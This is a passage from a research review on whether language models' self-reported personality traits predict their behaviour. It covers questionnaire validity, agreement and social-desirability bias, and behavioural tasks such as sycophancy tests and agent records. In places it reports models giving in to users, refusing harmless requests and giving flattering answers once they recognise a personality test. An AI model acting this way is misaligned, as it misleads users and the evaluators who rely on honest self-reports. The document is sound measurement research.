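The 300 items cover 12 tendencies that earlier research documented in models, including agreeing with users, refusing harmless requests, hedging and giving unrequested detail. Each tendency has 20 statements to rate from 1 to 5, about half of them reverse-scored, and five scenarios with four possible responses each. The statements describe what a model tends to do, not what it feels. They avoid "always" and "never", which tend to draw the same answer from everyone, and wording that makes agreement an admission of fault. Models uniformly disagree that they do something "unnecessarily",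 so one item on refusals reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

In March 2026, 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation. Contreras then ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, on the 240 rated statements. It produced five factors and kept 100 items:

- responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with them)
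- deference (staying within the request and withholding judgment)
- guardedness (caution and refusing ambiguous requests)
- boldness (originality and confident opinions)
- verbosity (unrequested preambles, disclaimers and offers)

The questionnaire looked sound by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree, was at least 0.93 for every factor, and researchers usually accept 0.7. The same factors also appeared in both halves of the runs. However, both halves came from the same 25 models, so this shows that those models answer consistently, but not that other models would yield the same factors. Removing OpenAI's four models from the analysis changed the verbosity factor considerably.

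To measure behaviour, Contreras had each model answer 20 everyday requests five times, which gave 2,500 responses. The requests invited the habits in question without requiring them. For example, one asked for restaurant recommendations, which a model can give with or without strong opinions. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the responses, three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500, and a program counted features such as words, disclaimers and offers of further help. No judge rated responses from its own developer's models.

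| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | Human ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The numbers are correlations across the 25 models. People and LLM judges agreed moderately well, so the models differed in ways that observers could see. The models' own answers barely reflected those differences, with an average correlation between self-report and human ratings of 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Self-report's failure on guardedness is the most telling, because people rated that factor most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, yet people rated it slightly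 more guarded than average.

Verbosity was the one factor on which self-report and behaviour roughly matched, with a correlation of 0.40. That is respectable, because the human ratings were noisy enough that even a perfect questionnaire could have reached only about 0.56. The result is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of this size would take about 50 models. The correlation was positive on 13 of the 20 requests when each was examined separately, which gives the result some support. The verbosity items don't measure length, since self-reported verbosity correlated at only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. It correlated at 0.35 with how often the model offered to do something more.

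In the responsiveness row, self-report correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings of behaviour but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A researcher who had used only LLM judges would have concluded that the questionnaire worked. The difference between the two correlations is just significant (*p* = 0.04) without correction for the other comparisons, so it needs repeating.

Part of the gap may come from the rating format. The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies, but the models' rankings on the two were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. If two ways of asking a model about itself give different results, it is not surprising that neither matches its open-ended responses.

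### Questionnaires and everyday queries

Song and colleagues measured behaviour by calculating how likely each of eight open models was to give particular responses to everyday queries. The models didn't have to write anything, because their output probabilities are available.

The queries came from Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions and dilemmas with five candidate responses each. Its developers had asked 681 people how closely each response matched their own thinking, and had also given them questionnaires. A response counts as agreeable if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with people's agreeableness scores on the questionnaires. A response can therefore be linked to a trait even if it contains no words that describe the trait. One agreeableness item asks whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

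A model's score for a trait *c* is the average log-probability of the responses linked to that trait:

score(*c*) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ (1/|*R*ₛ|) Σᵣ log *P*(*r* | *s*)

Here *S* is the set of queries with at least one response linked to the trait, *R*ₛ is the set of trait-linked responses to query *s*, and *P*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives response *r* to query *s*. The formula averages within each query first, so a query with three agreeable responses counts no more than a query with one.

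Song and colleagues then ranked each model's traits from strongest to weakest by both methods and compared the rankings. For the Big Five, the average rank correlation was 0.26 between the BFI-44 and the response probabilities, and 0.77 between the BFI-44 and a 10-item version. For ten personal values, the 40-item survey had a correlation of 0.31 with the response probabilities and 0.74 with a 21-item version.

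The comparison somewhat favors the questionnaires, because a short version of a questionnaire should agree with the long one. The Big Five result averages correlations that ranged from −0.50 for Gemma3-27B to 0.90 for Qwen3-235B, and with only five traits to rank, one or two swaps change a correlation a lot. Longer responses also have lower probabilities, though the gap remained when the researchers corrected for length. Using fixed responses is another limitation, because a model might never write any of them in practice. But the method did work for people. Their questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with, even when the researchers hadn't used their data to link responses to traits.

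A plausible reason for the gap is that models can easily recognise what questionnaire items measure. Song and colleagues asked seven of the models whether each item measured a given trait or value. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false matches. The average was 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.09 for the everyday queries.

Both studies tested default traits. Contreras compared models under one minimal instruction, and the rankings from Song and colleagues describe models with no assigned persona. These results show that a model's ordinary self-description poorly predicts its ordinary behaviour, but they don't show what happens when a prompt sets the trait.

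Song and colleagues also ran a test with demographic personas. They prompted seven models to be, for instance, over 80 or left-wing, and compared the resulting shifts in values with the differences between such groups in the European Social Survey. They measured similarity by the cosine, which is 1 when two sets of shifts point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.60 for the 40-item values survey and −0.03 for the response probabilities. Word matching probably doesn't explain the survey result, because a prompt about someone's age shares little vocabulary with items about values. More likely, the models had learned how older people tend to answer such surveys, but this did not affect how they would answer a query. A demographic persona suggests a value only indirectly, so this is a weaker test than a prompt that states a trait outright.

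### Biases in the answers

Models also have answering habits unrelated to any trait. The best documented is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) measured it as the gap between a respondent's average score on ordinary items and their average on reverse-scored items, after flipping the reverse-scored answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, the gap is close to zero for people, but it was 0.6 points for GPT-4 and 1.5 for both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. These models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted.

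Meyer and colleagues turned this into a way of separating trait from bias. Let *F* be the average answer to the ordinary items and *R* the average answer to the reverse-scored items before flipping. A trait pushes *F* and *R* in opposite directions, while a bias pushes them the same way. On a 1-to-5 scale, whose midpoint is 3, this gives

trait = 3 + (*F* − *R*)/2

bias = (*F* + *R*)/2 − 3

If a model averages 4.6 on the ordinary items and 2.4 on the reverse-scored ones, its trait score is 4.1 and its bias is 0.5. A model that answers 5 to everything has a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2. (The gap that Sühr and colleagues measured is twice this bias.)

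Meyer and colleagues applied the method to 56 models' answers to a 300-item Big Five inventory. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between almost 21,000 people. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than the average person. Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so training models to please users can't fully explain the bias.

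How much the bias affects the score depends on the share of items that are reverse-scored. If that share is *p*, the ordinary score equals the trait plus (1 − 2*p*) times the bias. The bias cancels when half the items are reverse-scored. The BFI-44 reverse-scores 16 of its 44 items, so about 27% of the bias stays in the overall average. If a questionnaire has no reverse-scored items, all of it stays.

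This matters most for agreeableness. A prompt that tells a model to be agreeable may make it agree with more statements of every kind, and on a questionnaire without reverse-scored items, this would look the same as a rise in the trait. Researchers should therefore calculate both the trait score and the agreement bias at every prompted level. The 81–90% figure describes default differences between models, so it does not apply to a graded battery.

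Reverse-scored items help less against social desirability, the tendency to give the flattering answer. A model with this tendency will agree that it is considerate and deny that it is rude, just as an agreeable model would. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) found that the effect grows with the number of items a model sees at once. GPT-4 scored 3.64 on agreeableness and 2.87 on neuroticism when given the items of a 100-item questionnaire one at a time, and 4.41 and 2.02 when given 20 at a time. Across the five traits, the average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

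This is probably because the models recognised the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five items with over 90% accuracy, and telling a model that it was taking one had about the same effect as showing it five items. Shuffling and paraphrasing the items made little difference, but wording them all in reverse cut the effect roughly in half. Giving items in batches also leaves a graded battery less room to measure increases. With a baseline of 4.41, a high-agreeableness prompt can add only 0.59 points.

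Those results come from GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and older models, but later results are similar. Song and colleagues compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, and found that this training raised questionnaire scores for socially desirable values in 11 of 12 comparisons. The same values rose in seven comparisons and fell in five when measured from response probabilities.

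The format of a question can matter as much as its content. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, gave ChatGPT the same 300 items with three sets of instructions from earlier studies. Its neuroticism score was 4.27, 3.20 or 2.52, depending on the instructions, and its openness score varied in a similar way, at 4.48, 3.32 and 2.57. Because two such different traits moved together, the model was probably responding to the format. Reversing the answer scale under the third set of instructions raised the neuroticism score from 2.52 to 3.55. Of 30 comparisons between formats, 29 were statistically significant.

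Finally, models do not reproduce the human structure of five separate traits. In people, the items of the BFI-2 fall into five groups that vary fairly independently. Sühr and colleagues gave three models 100 short personas, such as a vegan who works in marketing and does yoga, and found no such clean grouping in any model's answers. Cronbach's alpha was still as high as 0.94, which could easily have been mistaken for a sign of good measurement. The personas included little about personality, so trait prompts might produce clearer groups.

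Meyer and colleagues later attributed much of this apparent consistency to agreement bias, which makes items rise and fall together as a trait would. Across 29 questionnaire scales and behavioural tasks, the more reverse-scored items a measure had, the less its items agreed with each other in models (*r* = −0.95). A high alpha is therefore weak evidence of a trait unless about half the items are reverse-scored.

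### Giving the questionnaire

The safest default is to give each item in a fresh conversation, with the trait prompt at the top. The model then can't adjust an answer to match its earlier ones, and has less evidence that it is taking a personality test. This takes many calls: a 60-item questionnaire at five levels with 30 runs needs 9,000 answers for each wording of the prompt. Giving all the items in one conversation takes far fewer, and some designs require it because the task follows in the same conversation. The method should be the same at every level, since switching from single items to batches can change scores as much as a weak trait prompt would.

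If the items share a conversation, the researcher should reshuffle them for each run and record the order. The order of the answer options also needs care. Song and colleagues presented the scale once from high to low and once from low to high, then averaged the results. This evens out a preference for whichever option comes first, but Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the scale for every item did not remove the bias they measured. Reversing it for only half the items might, though nobody has tested that. Using at least two versions of the instructions is also worthwhile, because the instructions matter so much.

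Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary. Contreras used 30 runs at a temperature of 1, a fairly random setting. If the model's output probabilities are available, researchers can calculate its expected answer directly. For example, a model that gives 4 with a probability of 0.7 and 5 with a probability of 0.3 has an expected answer of 4.3. The two methods agreed almost perfectly (*r* = 0.999) in the seven models where Contreras could compare them, so probabilities can replace most of the repeated runs.

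To score the answers, a researcher extracts the number from each reply, flips the reverse-scored items and averages the items for each trait. Asking for a fixed format helps, but some replies will still contain extra text. Contreras looked for the requested format first and otherwise took the last valid number, because a model may repeat the scale before it answers.

Researchers should count refusals at each level separately from unreadable replies. Sühr and colleagues recorded every missing answer as a 3, which is risky in a graded battery. Suppose a model with an extremely disagreeable prompt would score 1 on all 12 agreeableness items but refuses four of them. Filling the gaps with 3s raises the average to 1.67 and makes the prompt look weaker than it was. Averaging only the answered items gives the right result here, but it can mislead if the model refuses the most unpleasant items and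 answers the mild ones. When refusals are common at one level and rare at the others, the scores are not comparable, and the researcher should rewrite that level's prompt before starting the task.

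## Choosing tasks that show the trait in behaviour

Once a questionnaire has shown that a prompt changes how a model describes itself, the researcher needs a task that can show whether the model also acts differently. To count as a measure of behaviour, the task must meet three conditions. The score must depend on something the model chooses or does. The task must not name the trait. And before running the experiment, the researcher must have a reason to expect people high in the trait to act differently from people low in it.

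The question "Would you give in if a user disputed a correct answer?" fails the first condition because the model only has to predict what it would do. The Canberra conversation meets that condition because the model has to either give in or keep its answer. The conversation would fail the second condition if the user asked for a considerate reply, since any model could follow that request without a trait prompt.

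The third condition rules out tasks unrelated to the trait. If a high-agreeableness prompt leaves a model's chess moves unchanged, this is no evidence against transfer, because there was no reason to expect agreeableness to affect chess. Researchers also need to predict the direction of the effect, such as whether a more agreeable model should give in to a user who denies that Canberra is Australia's capital or kindly insist that it is.

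### Kinds of task

Do measures differ in how closely they resemble a questionnaire. The table starts with the closest.

| Kind of task | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical vignette | Picks a response to a described situation | Stating how much it would pay to have a plain cup decorated |
| Psychological task | Gives short answers that follow a laboratory procedure | Answering a moral dilemma before and after hearing a user's opinion |
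| Game with payoffs | Makes repeated choices and sees what they earn | The foraging game with predators |
| Judged free text | Writes a normal reply, which people or a model then rate | Recommending restaurants |
| Record of an agent at work | Plans, runs commands and edits files to finish a job | Repairing software |

A model can answer a vignette much as it answers a questionnaire, by working out what a person with the prompted trait would say. That strategy is harder to use in a long game, where the model has to respond to gains and losses it didn't foresee. An agent repairing software has little reason to consider personality.

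The effect of a trait prompt is likely to be smaller and harder to detect in tasks that are less like the questionnaire. In a vignette, the researcher can keep everything except the trait prompt the same. When an agent repairs software, its behaviour also depends on the bug, the available tools and the model's skill. Finding an effect on the agent's work is therefore stronger evidence that the prompt changes behaviour than finding one on vignette answers, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

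### Four psychological tasks in text form

Han and colleagues turned four laboratory procedures into short prompts. The details of each conversion affect what its score means.

The risk-taking task was the Columbia Card Task. The prompt describes 32 face-down cards and gives the number of good and bad cards, the points for turning over a good one and the penalty for a bad one. Turning over a bad card also ends the game. The model states how many cards it would turn over, from 0 to 32, and that number is its risk-taking score. The original task is a game, but the text version is closer to a vignette because the model never turns over a card.

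The prompt also tells the model to maximise its total points, and this has a correct answer. Suppose 31 cards pay 10 points each and one costs 125. The average total from choosing *n* cards is then

*n*(190 − 5*n*)/32

which peaks at 56 points when *n* = 19. A model that works this out should answer 19 whether its trait prompt makes it cautious or bold, and a bold model that chose 25 would be disobeying the instruction. The models in this study were not reasoning models and had to reply with only a number, so they had little opportunity to do the sum. A newer model that reasons before answering could do it easily. Dropping the instruction to maximise points would leave more room for a taste for risk.

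The sycophancy test on moral dilemmas borrows from Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give a wrong answer. The model must first answer "yes" or "no", so a program can repeat the dilemma with a user who takes the opposite side, calls it more ethical and asks what the model thinks. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's answer.

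Some models would change their answer even if the user gave no opinion. If a model randomly answers "yes" to a dilemma 70% of the time, two independent answers will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Because the user always takes the side opposite the model's first answer, each of these random changes counts as sycophancy. To correct for this, researchers can also ask the second question without the user's opinion and subtract the resulting rate of change from the score.

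In the social bias task, the model sorts words between two groups. In one example it receives ten words, including "peace", "violence", "joy" and "hostile", and must write "Black" or "White" after each. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference, the sign shows which group the model favours and the absolute value shows how strongly. The procedure comes from the Implicit Association Test, in which researchers infer people's associations from how quickly they sort words. The text version uses only the sorting, not its speed, and a model can easily recognise the sorting as a test of prejudice.

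The absolute value also needs a baseline. Suppose a researcher scores the ten words by taking the share of pleasant words assigned to one group and subtracting the share of unpleasant words assigned to it. A model that sorts at random will have an average absolute score of about 0.25. A trait prompt that only makes sorting more erratic could therefore appear to make an unbiased model biased.

The fourth procedure tests honesty through confidence. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then receives the question and its own answer again and gives a second rating. Half the questions involve invented entities. Han and colleagues calculate two scores. Overconfidence is the average first rating, converted to a percentage, minus the percentage of correct answers. A model with an average confidence of 8 that gets 60% right is overconfident by 20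 points. The other score compares the two ratings.

Overconfidence counts as a measure of what the model does because it compares the model's claim with its answers, although a prompt that makes a model less accurate will also raise it. Comparing the two ratings is less convincing, since both are self-reports. The score from that comparison is also easy to misread, because a high value means more consistent ratings in the plots by Han and colleagues but less consistent ratings in their regression table.

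The researchers took the expected effect of each trait from research on people. For example, they expected risk-taking to rise with extraversion and openness, and to fall with conscientiousness, agreeableness and self-regulation. These expectations are less reliable when the human research doesn't closely match the task. For their persona experiment, they cite a 2008 study for the link between agreeableness and sycophancy, but its title refers to theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think or feel, which is quite different from giving in to a user on a moral dilemma.

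### Checking a task on people

A more direct way to establish the link is to give people both the task and the questionnaire. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, did this for a set of short scenarios based on the BFI-2, which divides each Big Five trait into three narrower facets. They adapted the scenarios from experiments in psychology and behavioural economics and tried to make each one depend on a single facet.

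One scenario concerns aesthetic sensitivity, a facet of openness. The respondent is buying a plain metal cup for their office desk. It costs 99 points and works perfectly. An artistic upgrade would add a painting, a line of poetry or music without making the cup any more useful. The respondent states the most they would pay for the upgrade, from 0 to 99 points, and explains the choice in about 50 words. A language model judge (GPT-5.4) scores the number and the explanation together from 1 to 5.

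Participants in China completed the scenarios and the BFI-2 on a website. If a scenario's scores did not correlate significantly with the matching facet, the researchers discussed what had gone wrong, rewrote the scenario and collected more data. After three rounds, 11 scenarios met the standard, covering 11 of the 15 facets. Each final correlation uses only the participants who completed the final version of that scenario, 94 for nine of the scenarios and 47 for the other two.

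| Trait | Correlation between each scenario and its facet |
|---|---|
| Extraversion | Sociability 0.53, assertiveness 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | Productiveness 0.54, organisation 0.41* |
| Openness | Aesthetic sensitivity 0.41, curiosity 0.36 |
| Neuroticism | Depression 0.33, anxiety 0.32, volatility 0.30* |
| Agreeableness | Compassion 0.28, trust 0.21 |

The asterisks mark the scenarios with 47 participants. These correlations are respectable for single tasks, since laboratory tasks usually correlate weakly with questionnaires. The agreeableness scenarios have the weakest correlations, which is unfortunate because much of the research on prompted traits concerns agreeableness.

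When Yang and colleagues combined the scenarios for each trait, the combined scores correlated with the matching trait at 0.38 to 0.56, and more weakly with the other traits. Some scenarios still correlated with the wrong trait, but the questionnaire scores for different traits also correlated with each other. People who rated themselves more extraverted also rated themselves less neurotic (−0.44) and more conscientious (0.39). Even a perfect task for extraversion would therefore correlate somewhat with neuroticism.

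The written explanation makes the correlations harder to interpret. Someone who writes "I don't care about art" has described their own personality, and the judge uses that description to score their behaviour. The follow-up question for the cup asks about the respondent's artistic requirements, and the judge sees the facet's definition and sample questionnaire items. Part of the correlation may therefore be between two self-descriptions. This is a bigger problem with a prompted model, which can repeat its trait prompt in the explanation whatever number it chose. A researcher reusing these scenarios should also score the number alone and check whether it still correlates with the questionnaire.

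#### Can the judge apply the rubric?

To check the judge, Yang and colleagues had four annotators use the same rubric to score 200 responses from five scenarios. Half the responses came from people and half from models. They compared the judge's scores with the annotators' median using a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa was 0.905, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores matched exactly 64% of the time and were within one point 98.5% of the time.

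That is excellent agreement, probably because the responses are so structured. Contreras's LLM judges agreed only moderately with people on ordinary chatbot responses. But the annotators followed the judge's rubric and read the same kind of material, so their agreement shows only that the judge applies the rubric as people do. The evidence that the rubric measures the trait still comes from the correlations with the questionnaire.

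#### Selecting scenarios by significance

Those correlations are probably too high, because the researchers kept only scenarios that passed a significance test. With 47 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A scenario with a true correlation of 0.20 would pass about a quarter of the time, and its measured correlation would then be at least 0.29. The volatility scenario only just passed, at 0.30 with 47 participants. So did the trust scenario, at 0.21 with 94 participants, where the threshold is about 0.20.

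Repeatedly rewriting scenarios also makes false positives more likely. A scenario with no relation to its facet has a 2.5% chance of producing a significant positive correlation, but with three independent attempts, the chance rises to about 7%. This can't explain correlations above 0.5, but it could explain a weak one. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the selection process may have contributed to the correlations and recommend testing the final scenarios on new participants. Until someone does, the scenarios with the strongest correlations are a safer choice than the full set.

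#### Putting task scores on the questionnaire's scale

A 4 from the judge may not mean the same as a 4 on the questionnaire, since the judge may be generous or avoid extreme scores. Yang and colleagues measure the gap between self-report and behaviour by subtracting one score from the other, so they needed the scores to be comparable. They used quantile mapping, which replaces each judge score with the questionnaire score that has the same rank.

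For example, suppose 20% of the judge's scores for a facet are below 4 and 70% are 4 or lower. A raw score of 4 then covers the 20th to the 70th percentile. The method averages the scores of the people between those percentiles on the questionnaire. If the average is 3.3, every raw 4 becomes 3.3.

This mapping corrects for a generous judge without changing the order of the scores. But it assumes that someone at the 70th percentile on the task belongs at the 70th percentile on the trait, which is hard to defend when the two correlate at 0.21. It also narrows the range of possible task scores. If 30% of the judge's scores are 5, a raw 5 becomes the average questionnaire score of the top 30% of people, which might be 4.3. A prompted model could rate itself 5 on the questionnaire but could never score above 4.3 on the task, however extreme its behaviour. Before comparing how far the two measures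 move, a researcher should calculate the highest and lowest scores the mapping allows.

#### Do links found in people hold for models?

Even a well-validated scenario has been shown to link a trait to behaviour only in people. Someone buying a cup will see it every day and could spend the points on something else, but a model will never see the cup and gives up nothing by offering 80 points. Its offer might depend on how it interprets "maximum", or on a habit of choosing round numbers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the human links are a meaningful reference for models, and they advise caution.

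The assumption is easier to defend for prompted traits than for default ones. A trait prompt is an instruction to act like a certain kind of person, so data from people show what staying in character would look like. If people with high aesthetic sensitivity offer more for the upgrade, a model prompted to have it should too. A researcher who treats an unprompted model's offer of 80 points as evidence of its own openness would also need to show that models' offers vary for the same reasons as people's. In both cases, data from a fairly homogeneous group of Chinese participants may be a poor guide to how other people would respond.

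### Why a battery needs many tasks

The cup scenario also depends on things unrelated to aesthetic sensitivity, such as how a respondent thinks about prices. Other tasks have their own irrelevant influences, and averaging across tasks lets these partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of such an average:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of tasks and *r* is their average correlation with each other. Reliability (*R*) is the expected correlation between the average score on these *k* tasks and the average score on another *k* tasks of the same kind. If *r* is 0.2, one task has a reliability of 0.20, two have 0.33, five have 0.56 and ten have 2/2.8, or 0.71. Reaching 0.80 takes 16 tasks.

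Low reliability makes real correlations look weaker. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and behaviour is 0.5 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, so it would be about 0.21 with a single task and about 0.40 with ten. A researcher who used one task might conclude that self-reports barely predict behaviour, when much of the weakness came from the task's low reliability.

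Jung and Na (2026), in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, give a numerical example using judges instead of tasks. They had 32 simulated users talk to a chatbot and used their ratings to compare 15 tasks. The reliability was 0.290 for one simulated user and 0.929 for all 32, exactly what the formula gives. This follows from how they calculated reliability, so it illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. They also repeated one task, which is more informative. Individual users' scores in the two runs were uncorrelated (a correlation of 0.003), but the average of all 32 changed by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

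Running one task many times gives a precise estimate for that task, but the prompt may affect other tasks differently. Suppose a trait prompt moves behaviour by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but the effect varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 0.4. The prompt would move behaviour in the wrong direction in about 23% of tasks, and running one of those a thousand times would make the researcher more certain of the wrong conclusion. The average effect over ten tasks would be in the wrong direction less than 1% of the time.

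The extra tasks have to measure the same trait, because averaging uncorrelated tasks leaves the reliability at zero. They should also differ in format. If a higher number always indicates more of the trait, a model that tends to give high numbers will seem to have the trait in every task, much as agreement bias inflates scores on a questionnaire without reverse-scored items. So in some tasks the trait should predict a lower number, a refusal or a shorter reply.

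By this standard, most sets of tasks are small. Yang and colleagues used two scenarios for each trait except neuroticism, which had three, and Han and colleagues tested each of their prompted traits on one task. It is easy to run a model on more scenarios but much harder to validate each one on people. A reasonable compromise is to use a few validated tasks alongside a larger set of unvalidated ones, and report the two groups separately.

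### A trust score that may not measure behaviour

Jung and Na also report one of the strongest apparent links between a prompted trait and behaviour. Each simulated user had a Big Five profile, and the more agreeable users gained more trust in the chatbot during the conversation (*r* = 0.754). Frustration correlated with neuroticism about as strongly (*r* = 0.756), but engagement was unrelated to extraversion (*r* = 0.057). Jung and Na take the first two results as evidence that the profiles produce real differences in behaviour.

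But trust here was self-reported rather than shown in behaviour. After every turn, each simulated user recorded in a private diary a quality score, any problems it had noticed and an updated emotional state, which included trust and frustration. According to the paper, this update depends on the user's Big Five profile as well as the chatbot's reply, and it repeatedly raises frustration in users with high neuroticism.

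The correlation could therefore have arisen in two ways. If the model chose the trust values itself, they are a say measure, because they are self-reports by a model that had been told how agreeable to be. If a formula calculated them from the profile, they are a setting of the simulation, and the correlation partly restates the formula.

Other results from the same study suggest that the profiles affected the conversations much less. The identity of the simulated user accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in quality scores with one pair of models and 1.0% with another. One would expect 32 users with such different personalities to vary more than that in how well their conversations went, or at least in how generously they scored them.

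The study does contain a better measure, although it concerns expertise instead of personality. A separate model scored all 960 conversations without knowing who the simulated user was supposed to be. It gave an average of 0.909 to conversations led by experts and 0.934 to those led by novices, probably because experts asked harder questions. In a similar test of trust, a scorer who can't see the profile could count how often a simulated user acts on the chatbot's advice without checking it.

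A researcher can catch this mislabelling by tracing a score to its source. A score that comes from the model's description of its own state is a self-report, even if the model wrote that description during a task.

### Traits from records of agents at work

All of these tasks start with a trait and test for matching behaviour. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with behaviour instead in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*. They collected 345,667 existing records from 21 public benchmarks, in which agents did jobs such as fixing software, answering research questions and using websites. After removing unusable records and limiting how many came from any one combination of model, task and software, they analysed 27,803 records from 80 models to find habits that distinguish one model from another.

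Zhao and colleagues used a language model to label every step in each record with the kinds of action it contained, such as planning, reasoning or executing. From these labels, they calculated 211 features, including how often an agent plans and how often a plan follows an evaluation. They also used a word-counting program to measure 107 features of the agent's language, such as its use of negations or pronouns, after removing code and other text that wasn't prose. They then adjusted all the features for the task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools.

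A feature had to pass three tests before they would treat it as a possible trait.

| Requirement | How they tested it | Features remaining, of 318 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable within a task | Two random halves of the records give similar averages (reliability of at least 0.7) | 179 |
| Consistent across tasks | Models that score high on one task tend to score high on others (average correlation of at least 0.3) | 118 |
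| Different between models | At least 10% of the variation lies between models | 79 |

The second test is especially useful for choosing do measures because it supplies the correlation needed for the Spearman-Brown formula. How often one plan follows another had an average correlation of 0.65 across tasks, which gives two tasks combined a reliability of 0.79. Habits that appear throughout an agent's work may therefore need far fewer tasks than one-off choices do.

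A factor analysis then reduced the 79 features to six dimensions. Two concern actions. Planful models keep stating what they will do next, and deliberate models analyse what they have just seen before acting. The other four concern language, and Zhao and colleagues called them talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist.

The models' Big Five questionnaire scores were almost unrelated to these dimensions. The correlations averaged 0.11 in size, and none was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Conscientiousness correlated with planfulness at 0.12, and extraversion with the energetic dimension at 0.07. The correlation between agreeableness and the responsible dimension was 0.20 in size, but in the wrong direction.

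This is useful evidence that self-reports fail to predict ordinary work, because nobody designed the work as a personality test. But the names of the behavioural dimensions make some of the comparisons look closer than they are. A model scores as energetic if it writes phrases like "let me check" and "Great", and as responsible if it uses words like "we", "you", "please" and "thanks". An extraverted person might do neither while debugging software. Zhao and colleagues found the dimensions first, then named them and matched them to the Big Five by meaning, without checking the match on people. A correlation near zero could therefore mean that models describe themselves inaccurately, or that the self-reports and the behavioural scores measure different things.

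The labels for actions are also doubtful. A person labelled 56 steps from eight records, and the pooled kappa between that person and the labelling model was only 0.30. For planning, kappa was 0.22, and the model found planning in 22 steps while the person found it in 11. Random mistakes would average out over hundreds of thousands of steps, but a consistent mistake, such as treating a confident tone as a plan, could look like a stable trait of models that write confidently.

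Differences in planfulness between models may also partly reflect skill. More planful models completed more of their tasks (*r* = 0.38) and tended to be newer (*r* = 0.42). This is less of a concern when a researcher compares the same model under different trait prompts, as long as the prompts don't change how well it does the tasks.

Zhao and colleagues studied models without assigned traits, but a graded battery could use the same features. The researcher would run one agent at every prompted level on the same jobs with the same harness, then count what it did. Features based on actions are better than features based on words, since a prompt for high extraversion could easily make the agent add "Great!" to every step without changing a single command. The researcher should also check a sample of the labels at each level by hand, in case the prompt affects how the labelling model classifies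 a step more than what the agent does.

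## Running questionnaire and task in one conversation or two

A researcher can give the model the questionnaire and the task in one conversation or in two. In a same-session test, the trait prompt, the questionnaire and the task are in one conversation, so the model's ratings are in its context when it starts the task. In a separate-session test, the questionnaire and the task are in different conversations that share only the trait prompt.

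Suppose a model rates "I am considerate" 5, and a user then insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If both happen in one conversation, the 5 is part of the text the model is continuing, and the model may give in partly to match it. If the user's claim comes in a new conversation, the rating is absent, so if higher self-ratings still go with more giving in, the link has to come from the trait prompt or from the model itself. Separate conversations are also closer to ordinary use, because people rarely give a chatbot a personality test before asking it a question.

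### How one part of a conversation affects the next

Models can follow their earlier answers closely, even when those answers are fake. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave models a 120-item personality questionnaire in one conversation. The models chose the middle option, "neither accurate nor inaccurate", for only two or three items. When the researchers falsified the history to show the middle option for every earlier item, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it for 30 to 35 items, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. Newer models may be less affected, but the test is easy to repeat on them.

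Keeping the conversation history also made answers look more stable. When Sandhan and colleagues changed the order of the answer options, GPT-4 Turbo's scores stayed identical on 45% of items without the history and 91% with it. The model may simply have been continuing the pattern of its earlier answers rather than showing a firmer personality.

When the questionnaire and the task share a conversation, answering the questionnaire first may change what the model does in the task. If the task comes first, the model's behavior is already in its context when it rates itself. A model that has just accepted Sydney might therefore rate itself as more agreeable, which would make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is.

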